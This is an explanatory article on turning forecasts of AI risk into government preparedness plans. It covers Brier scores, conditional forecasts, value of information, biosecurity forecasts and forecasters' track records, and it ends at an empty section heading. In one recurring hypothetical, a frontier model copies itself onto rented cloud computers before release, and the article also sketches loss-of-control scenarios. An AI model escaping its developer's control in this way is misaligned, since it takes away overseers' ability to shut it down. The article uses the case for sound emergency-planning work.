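# Turning forecasts of AI risk into preparedness plans

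## Forecasts, warnings and preparedness plans

Preparedness planning for AI risk gets governments and other bodies ready for emergencies that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. It draws on two older fields, forecasting and emergency planning. Forecasters, first in meteorology and later in politics and intelligence work, learned to assign probabilities to uncertain events and check them against what happened. Emergency planners learned to decide who does what before a flood or an epidemic, because there is no time to do so during one. The two fields have barely worked together on AI. Forecasters publish probabilities and dates for dangerous AI abilities, but governments make little use of them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because nobody combines the predictions and scenarios into statements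 of what a government must be able to do.

### Forecasts, scenarios, trend lines and warnings

A forecast is a stated probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date. If any of these three parts is missing, nobody can check the forecast later. The wording of the event can also change the forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of human labour, which sounds like a very similar event, the median date was 2116.

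A scenario describes a course of events so that planners can think it through, and it does not need to include a probability. In a short example from Mengesha and colleagues, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) copies itself onto rented cloud computers before its developer has released it. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown, all without knowing how likely this is. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners prepare for contingencies, such as a crisis over Taiwan, while still disagreeing about how likely they are.

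A trend line summarises past measurements. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Predicting a date from this trend requires assuming that it continues, and to make a forecast, the forecaster must also state how sure they are. The date depends heavily on the pace assumed. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI systems could carry out week-long pieces of work by the late 2020s at the seven-month pace, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster pace of the latest data held.

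Disaster agencies use the word "warning" more strictly than most people do. *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes a warning as a message from an official source that is authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable. The warning is one of four elements of a system, along with knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, and people who are ready to respond. If any one element fails, the whole system can fail. By that standard, a forecaster who raises an estimate from 5% to 10% on a public website has not issued a warning, because she has no official standing and nobody has planned a response to the change.

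### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have misjudged it, or this may have been the one time in ten. A long run of forecasts is more informative because it shows her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20%, roughly as they had predicted, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more.

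Good calibration is not enough, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier wanted a score that would also reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. He wanted it to be proof against gaming as well, because forecasters under the older scoring systems sometimes announced what would score well instead of what they expected. The Brier score, in the form now usual, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

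Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, because he counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately.) Suppose a forecaster answers four questions:

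| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.125. Someone who said "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew that one event in four would happen, but not which, and so said "25%" every time, would have scored about 0.19. The forecaster beat both, despite the bad miss on the second question.

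Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) score on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 10% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Rounding down to zero raises it to 0.10, and exaggerating to 30% to get attention raises it to 0.13.

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare catastrophes. If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no disaster happens, their scores differ by less than 0.0001. Yet a government might spend very differently depending on which forecast it used. Only a very long record could show which forecaster is more accurate, and no such record exists for an event that has never happened. Trust in forecasts of AI catastrophes therefore depends heavily on whether skill at short-range questions carries over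 to AI.

### Where the numbers come from

Most published estimates about AI come from one of five kinds of work:

- Expert surveys, in which researchers put the same questions to large numbers of people who work on AI and report the middle answer and the spread.
- Superforecaster panels, in which organisers recruit people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and sometimes have them argue matters out with specialists.
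- Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which pool the estimates of anyone who cares to enter and give scores or winnings to those who turn out right.
- Trend extrapolation, in which groups such as METR and Epoch AI track a measurement (the computing power that goes into training frontier models, for instance, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010) and extend the curve.
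- Scenario writing, in which authors trace one course of events in detail, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025), a story in which AI systems come to automate AI research.

Sarma and colleagues point out that most of these methods estimate when an ability will first exist, probably inside the company that built the model. Wide use comes later, and measurable effects on society later still. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, though software can spread much faster. Officials worried about jobs can watch for these later stages, but those worried about attacks can't rely on them, because a dangerous ability may do harm before many people have it.

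### The catastrophes in question

Planners concentrate on four kinds of event. In an AI-assisted biological attack, someone uses an AI model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals, banks or power grids. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take over a state or to make itself unaccountable to courts and voters.

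Mengesha and colleagues group their scenarios into much the same categories. They call the last one "power concentration" and define it more broadly, to include cases that nobody intended and cases where those gaining power have lawful authority. They class only seven of their 28 scenarios as existential, the highest of three severity levels, and the rest as national emergencies or global catastrophes. Governments need to prepare before human-level AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues observe that models well short of that level could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity and biology.

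### What a preparedness plan contains

Emergency planners agree on what belongs in a plan. In its *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked for a plan that sets out who will do what, when, with what resources and by what authority. In *Preparedness* (2017), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) lists stockpiles, training and field exercises, and says they all must have formal institutional, legal and budgetary backing. A plan for an AI emergency must therefore meet six requirements, and the example of the model that copies itself onto rented computers can illustrate them.

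The plan names one agency to lead, and the other agencies know which one it is. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) tells planners to settle this in advance whenever possible. The lead agency has the legal powers it needs, in this case perhaps the power to make a cloud company open its records or switch machines off. It has money it can spend the same day, without waiting for a vote, and equipment such as a means of communication that does not run over the affected network. Its staff are trained, have rehearsed the job, and have met their counterparts at the AI companies before the emergency. The plan also sets a condition for starting the response, such as a confirmed report from the developer that a copy of the model is running on somebody else's machines. All this is done beforehand because, according to FEMA, emergencies often move too fast and become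 too complex for anyone to improvise well.

A plan can have all six parts and still fit the wrong emergency. UNDRR's *Contingency planning* (2017) makes scenarios the basis of contingency plans and calls for planners to update and rehearse the plans regularly. Britain's experience shows why. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had picked roughly the right danger. But their preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, and Mengesha and colleagues blame that omission for the ineffective response to COVID-19. FEMA tells planners to treat a plan as flexible, not as a script, but this helps only if planners have considered more than one way an emergency could unfold.

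### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a panel of forecasters tells the head of a health ministry's emergency unit that there is a 10% chance that, within a year, the public will have access to an AI model that could guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. She believes them, but she still has to decide whether to order protective masks, ask the treasury for money, call the AI companies or get on with her other work, and she can't tell which from the probability alone. She would be more worried if the forecast were 20%, but she still wouldn't know which to choose.

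Part of her difficulty is that the number concerns a capability rather than an attack, so she cannot work out the expected harm from it. She also can't tell whether anything she could do would change the odds. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of forecasts in general, and want forecasters to estimate how their forecasts would change under different policies. Even with those estimates, two officials who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently, because their budgets, powers and tolerance for risk differ.

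To get from the 10% to a working plan, she and her colleagues would have to take these steps:

1. Ask forecasting questions whose answers would change a decision, such as how far a particular safeguard would lower the chance of an attack.
2. Judge how much trust the answers deserve, given how forecasters have done on AI so far.
3. Decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. A 10% chance may justify a cheap measure and not a ruinous one.
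4. Agree on triggers, meaning observable conditions that start a named action, before anyone is under pressure.
5. Work out what the government must be able to do once a trigger goes off, and which of those things it cannot do yet.
6. Compare the lead time (the time between a usable warning and the harm) with the time it takes to put defences in place, a comparison that defenders against cyberattacks have to make.
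7. Watch for early signs, with people on hand who can respond within days.
8. Get leaders to act on a warning when it comes.
9. Find an institution that can run all of this and keep it going.

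## Asking forecasting questions that a decision depends on

Many AI forecasters try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Even an official who knew the exact date would have trouble using it, because dangerous abilities may come years before AGI and effects on jobs years after. The date matters more for slow projects. Anyone starting a defence that takes ten years to build should know that some AI company leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

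The official might ask about attacks instead, but even a good answer may not help her decide what to do. If she hears that the chance of an attack is 20%, she still won't know whether a particular law would cut it to 5% or leave it at 20%. Sarma and colleagues think this gap partly explains why decision-makers have underused forecasts. They doubt that forecasters will routinely estimate the effects of investments, strategies and diplomatic moves unless senior officials direct it.

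### Working back from the decision

Suppose the official at the health ministry is deciding whether to press for a law on companies that make DNA to order. The law would force them to screen their customers and to look for suspicious orders. She can get from this decision to a useful forecast in four steps:

1. She writes down the decision and the alternative, which here is to leave screening to the companies' good will.
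2. She lists what would change her mind. She might drop the law if attackers could easily get DNA elsewhere, or push harder if AI put virus-making within reach of many more people.
3. She turns each item into a question that somebody can settle later. Nobody can settle "Will AI make bioterrorism easier?" People can settle "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?", provided the question also names who decides whether humans caused it.
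4. She asks forecasters for the probability of the harm twice, once supposing that the law is in force and once supposing that it isn't.

The last step produces a pair of conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that hold if something else happens or if somebody takes some measure. Subtracting one from the other gives her what she wanted to know:

Effect of the measure = P(harm without the measure) − P(harm with the measure)

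If forecasters put the chance of an epidemic in a given year at 0.9% without the law and 0.5% with it, the law would lower the chance by 0.4 percentage points, or prevent about one epidemic in every 250 such years. Both forecasts have to cover the same year and use the same definition of an epidemic and the same assumptions about AI, or the difference between them will reflect more than the law's effect. Whether the reduction justifies the law's cost is a separate question.

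### A worked case: language models and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, put questions of this kind to specialists in a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. It summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The panel consisted of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then asked again under thirteen different assumptions about what LLMs could do. These are some of the experts' median answers:

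| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but two safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard is a legal requirement that DNA companies screen customers and orders. The other would require AI companies to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety rules. Together the safeguards lower the probability from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points that reverses nearly nine-tenths of the rise caused by AI. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this drop would save at least 850 lives in 2028 on average. The 0.4% was forecast under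 the influenza assumption, so subtracting it from the 1.5% would be a mistake.

An official should use these figures with care. The 0.4% applies only if both safeguards are in place, and she may be able to get only one of them. It also depends on companies keeping their best models closed, so it doesn't cover a world with equally capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experts' median was also slightly lower for an AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus than for one that does well on a test, even though the first sounds more dangerous. With only 46 experts this may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

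The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by the research organisations SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 expert virologists helped write it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

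FRI also asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. The panel had treated the 1.5% as a number for the next decade, but the condition it depended on had already been met.

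When FRI later surveyed a panel of 77 forecasters, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that planners might have expected from the earlier conditional forecast, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was no higher even though the event was slightly broader this time, because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition comes true, though the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two surveys asked different people.

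### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

To estimate a law's effect, the official needs to know how likely harm would be if the law were passed. A conditional forecast gives the probability of harm in futures where the law exists, which may differ from other futures in ways the law didn't cause.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Forecasters on a prediction platform gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. Their other forecasts implied a 5.4% chance if NATO did not. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes, and then to escalation. But the same numbers could arise even if the no-fly zone itself had no effect. Declaring one would show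 that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might also escalate in other ways, such as by sending tanks.

The outcome being forecast can also influence the decision. For example, voters frightened by rising carbon emissions might demand a climate treaty. A forecaster would then be right to expect higher emissions in futures with a treaty than in those without one, even if the treaty had no effect on emissions.

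The same problem could make a good DNA-screening law look dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that terrorists try and fail to release a virus next year, and that governments are much more likely to pass the law if they do. These invented figures show the risk of a later epidemic:

| What happens next year | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
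| A failed attack | 2% | 1% | 90% |
| No attack | 0.4% | 0.2% | 10% |

The law halves the risk in both rows. But a failed attack occurs in nine out of ten futures with the law and only one in ten without it, so the forecast given the law is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.92%, while the forecast given no law is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.56%. Both forecasts are correct, but an official who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the law made an epidemic more likely. Passing the law in every future, rather than in none, would cut the average risk from 1.2% to 0.6%.

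FRI avoided part of this trouble in its questions about safeguards by telling respondents to assume a fixed level of AI capability. They therefore had no reason to take a screening law as a sign that AI had become more dangerous, though they may still have taken it as a sign of competent government. The 1.5% is harder to read as an effect of the test score. A high score on a virology test is evidence of what else the models can do, but it doesn't itself cause epidemics, and training models to fail the test without changing their other abilities wouldn't make the world safer.

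The surest remedy is to choose at random, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die and choosing at random only if it lands on 20. Forecasters then have a reason to predict the effect of a random choice, and the decision-maker is usually still free to decide. Governments are unlikely to pass laws this way. An easier option is to ask about harm that occurs well after the measure takes effect. Such harm can't have caused the measure, but something else could still cause both.

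Researchers can run randomised trials on smaller questions. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly gave some of 153 novices access to LLMs and let the others use only the internet. All of them spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of those with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because access was random, the result is evidence about how LLMs affected novices' performance, at least for the models of summer 2025. The trial didn't measure how much novices' skill matters to the risk of an epidemic, so forecasters still had to judge that. They said they would put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without.

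Another approach is to model the causal steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts with a hypothetical rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. If a study of the other steps in an attack also gave worrying results, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The paper describes these estimates as highly uncertain. An official who disagrees with them can at least see which step to dispute, and can change that step to represent the effect of a law.

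### What an answer is worth

Forecasters' time costs money, and trials cost more, so planners have to choose which questions to ask. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person expects to do by learning an answer before she decides, so an answer that could not change her decision has no value.

Suppose the official can buy a stockpile of masks and drugs for $30 million, and that it would prevent $1 billion of losses if an outbreak happened. She thinks an outbreak has a 2% chance. Her expected loss without the stockpile is $20 million, less than the price, so she doesn't buy. She could first pay for a trial that tests whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, and she sees a 20% chance that it will:

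| Trial result | Chance of the result | Chance of an outbreak given the result | Expected loss without the stockpile | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps | 20% | 6% | $60 million | Buy, for $30 million |
| AI doesn't help | 80% | 1% | $10 million | Don't buy |

If she waits for the result, her expected cost is 0.2 × $30 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $14 million. That is $6 million less than before, so the trial is worth up to $6 million to her.

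Suppose someone could tell her whether an AI model will pass a general test of human-level intelligence this year. She thinks a pass and a failure are equally likely, and that a pass would raise the chance of an outbreak to 2.4% while a failure would lower it to 1.6%. Her expected loss would be $24 million after a pass and $16 million after a failure. Both are below $30 million, so she wouldn't buy the stockpile either way, and the answer is worth nothing for this decision.

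Forecasting researchers often use "value of information" for something else, namely how far an answer would be expected to change a person's beliefs. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives a way to calculate it that needs only a few probabilities. With U as the outcome that matters and C as the event in the question, a version of the calculation is:

Share of uncertainty resolved = 1 − [P(C) × H(U given C) + P(not C) × H(U given not C)] / H(U)

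H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain and highest at 50%. By this measure, the trial would resolve about 8% of the official's uncertainty about an outbreak, and the intelligence test about 0.4%. An advantage of the measure is that nobody needs to put a price on anything. But it gives the intelligence test a score above zero, even though the test could not affect her decision about the stockpile.

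Of the 65 forecasters who returned for a second survey after seeing the results of Active Site's trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An official who would act only above 0.5% would not have acted on either estimate. A repeat of the trial could change her decision, because finding a fivefold benefit from LLMs would bring the estimate to 0.7%. But the forecasters thought such a large benefit unlikely in the near future, which lowers the amount she should pay for the repeat.

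### Conditional trees

Planners still need to find the questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method of getting them from experts. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make an important outcome more or less likely, with the outcome at the end. In a toy example, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the probability of infection, and learning that the same person has also been exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5.

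The researchers, most of them at FRI, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate considerably and had, in their view, at least a 10% chance of happening, usually as increasingly strong warning signs at three successive dates. A team of question writers turned these ideas into 75 precisely worded questions. For example, they turned one interviewee's worry about AI systems taking control of people's lives into a list of events to check for by 2030, such as AI systems in some country preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

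Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best new question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, reduced the forecasters' uncertainty by 6.34%. The popular question closest to "when will AGI arrive?", which asked when machines would match human intelligence, reduced it by 0.14%.

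The sample was small, at eight people, and the researchers asked for some of the forecasts in a minute or less. The results also seem to depend on who judges the questions. The superforecasters, who were sceptical of AI risk, learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the more worried experts preferred questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had made AI systems safe. The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

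Molly points out that experts can also use the trees to check their forecasts. An expert may first give an outcome a 10% chance, then think about a related event and find that her answers imply 13%. Two experts can compare their trees to see whether they disagree about the chance of an event or about what it would lead to.

Human extinction by 2100, though, is too distant an outcome for a planner to base this year's budget on. She could put the 2028 epidemic at the end of the tree instead. She would also have to add her own measure, because the interviewers didn't restrict the trees to causes, and an event can be an excellent warning sign even if she couldn't prevent it. McCaslin and colleagues leave policies to a later stage of work, in which experts and forecasters predict which ones would reduce the risk most and what they might cost.

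### Breaking a strategic question into indicators

Some strategic questions have no single outcome to put at the end of a tree. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built its Foretell project for questions such as how relations between the United States and China would affect the AI industry. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method.

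They began with three scenarios for 2025, each of which called for different policies. In one, tensions between the US and China had eased and AI companies employed people all over the world, which would change what export controls and immigration rules could do. They then listed trends that would point towards each scenario. Nobody can measure "rising tensions" directly, so they chose four indicators: US-China trade, visas for Chinese workers of exceptional ability, American public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

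Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. They saw the past data for each indicator and predicted its future values, and the researchers compared these predictions with a projection of the past trend. For 2021 the crowd expected $505 billion of trade, $142 billion below the projection. The researchers divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, which gave a score of 0.9. They did this so that a surprise in a steady series would count for more than one of the same size in an erratic series. The average score across all four indicators was 0.6 in the direction of rising tensions.

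That score depends on how much weight each indicator gets. It rose to 0.8 when Page and colleagues gave trade half the weight and the flights only a tenth. They decided against calculating a single score for each scenario because, with so few indicators, averaging again would multiply such errors without adding insight.

The project's successor keeps the general approach. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), analysts split a strategic question into "drivers" that influence it, split those again if necessary, and choose "signals", which are specific events or measurements that forecasters can predict. They then combine the forecasts into a report, index or dashboard for decision-makers.

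An official can use indicators of this kind to judge which future seems to be on its way, but not to work out what she could do about it. Page and colleagues hoped that forecasting would reduce policy arguments to specific uncertainties, such as the effect of an export control on American chipmakers. To estimate that effect, forecasters would have to predict the chipmakers' sales both with and without the control, and say what else they expected to differ between the two cases.

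## How reliable forecasts about AI have been

An official can decide how far to trust a weather forecaster by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened. AI forecasters have a much shorter record, and most of it concerns what AI models can do. Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI have resolved, meaning that the date has passed and somebody has established the outcome.

### Forecasts of test scores

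In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would get on several standard tests over the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored just over 50%. When Steinhardt checked again in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), the forecasters he had paid had done worst, while the crowd on Metaculus had been well calibrated, though on only two tests.

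FRI ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from test scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposed views could change each other's minds, and whether the most accurate short-range forecasters had distinctive long-range views.

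By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
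| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts missed badly. Someone who gives 2.3% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, and someone who gives 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a person gets by always answering "50%".

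The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. This may be because people expect fast progress in the field they work in, which happened to be right for AI, rather than because the specialists understood it better. Specialists also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

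Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. FRI thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend line.

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its members disagree widely. In the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the remainder to each expert's own uncertainty.

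In late 2025 FRI asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast appears to have been off by about four years, but the score rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment under FRI's post. A model that could really solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The question also asks for the best score by any model, which allows more chances for a lucky result.

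### METR's task-length measure

METR's measure is harder to exhaust than an ordinary test, because its scale is time and not the percentage of questions answered. METR has an AI model attempt software tasks of different lengths, and then fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour. The hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

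Forecasters have also been too cautious about the 50% horizon. At the start of 2026 the longest was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Soon after making her own forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more.

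FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon any AI will reach by the end of 2026. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and the record when it opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. The question doesn't resolve until December, but the record can only rise, so the public's median is already too low.

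The experts' median of 3.4 hours is almost exactly the result of starting at 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, the pace from 2019 to 2025, though a median can't show whether they reasoned that way. Their longer-range answer implies a slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, but if the Mythos figure doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. An official who uses the 2030 date is assuming that progress will slow, which no data up to May 2026 suggested.

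METR's time-horizon measure has limits. In the May 2026 edition of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons* points out that METR fixes the success rate at 50% or 80% without asking how often people succeed at tasks of the same length, so it is unclear what horizon would count as human level. The tasks are also software tasks, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can help in a laboratory.

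### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasters with high expectations of AI have also made errors, by predicting progress too early. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, because it contains many numerical predictions that the same forecasters later checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that the predicted quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year away takes about a year and a half. The forecasters chose the measures and graded their own predictions, but they had little reason to invent a result that made them look too hasty.

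Some of the scenario's error came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. METR then published a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster, as Sarma and colleagues recount. The AI Futures Project later told a reader that it had set its early-2025 estimate too high because it did not yet have this trial. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than in the scenario, according to a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts by someone who worked on the grading.

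Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. But the timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's own median when they began to write, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

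Looser predictions were less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the year, which the compiler marks as mostly false. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also discusses forecasters who overshot, and argues that as a group they shouldn't change their views much because of it. One reason for caution is that a forecaster's accuracy on test scores can reveal little about her accuracy on when human-level AI will arrive. She may expect scores to rise sharply and still think human-level AI is decades away, because she doubts that the tests measure what matters.

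Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved so much that it is hard to rely on any one of them. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. Sarma and colleagues also cite an older analysis of 95 predictions, which found that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

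### Errors about harm

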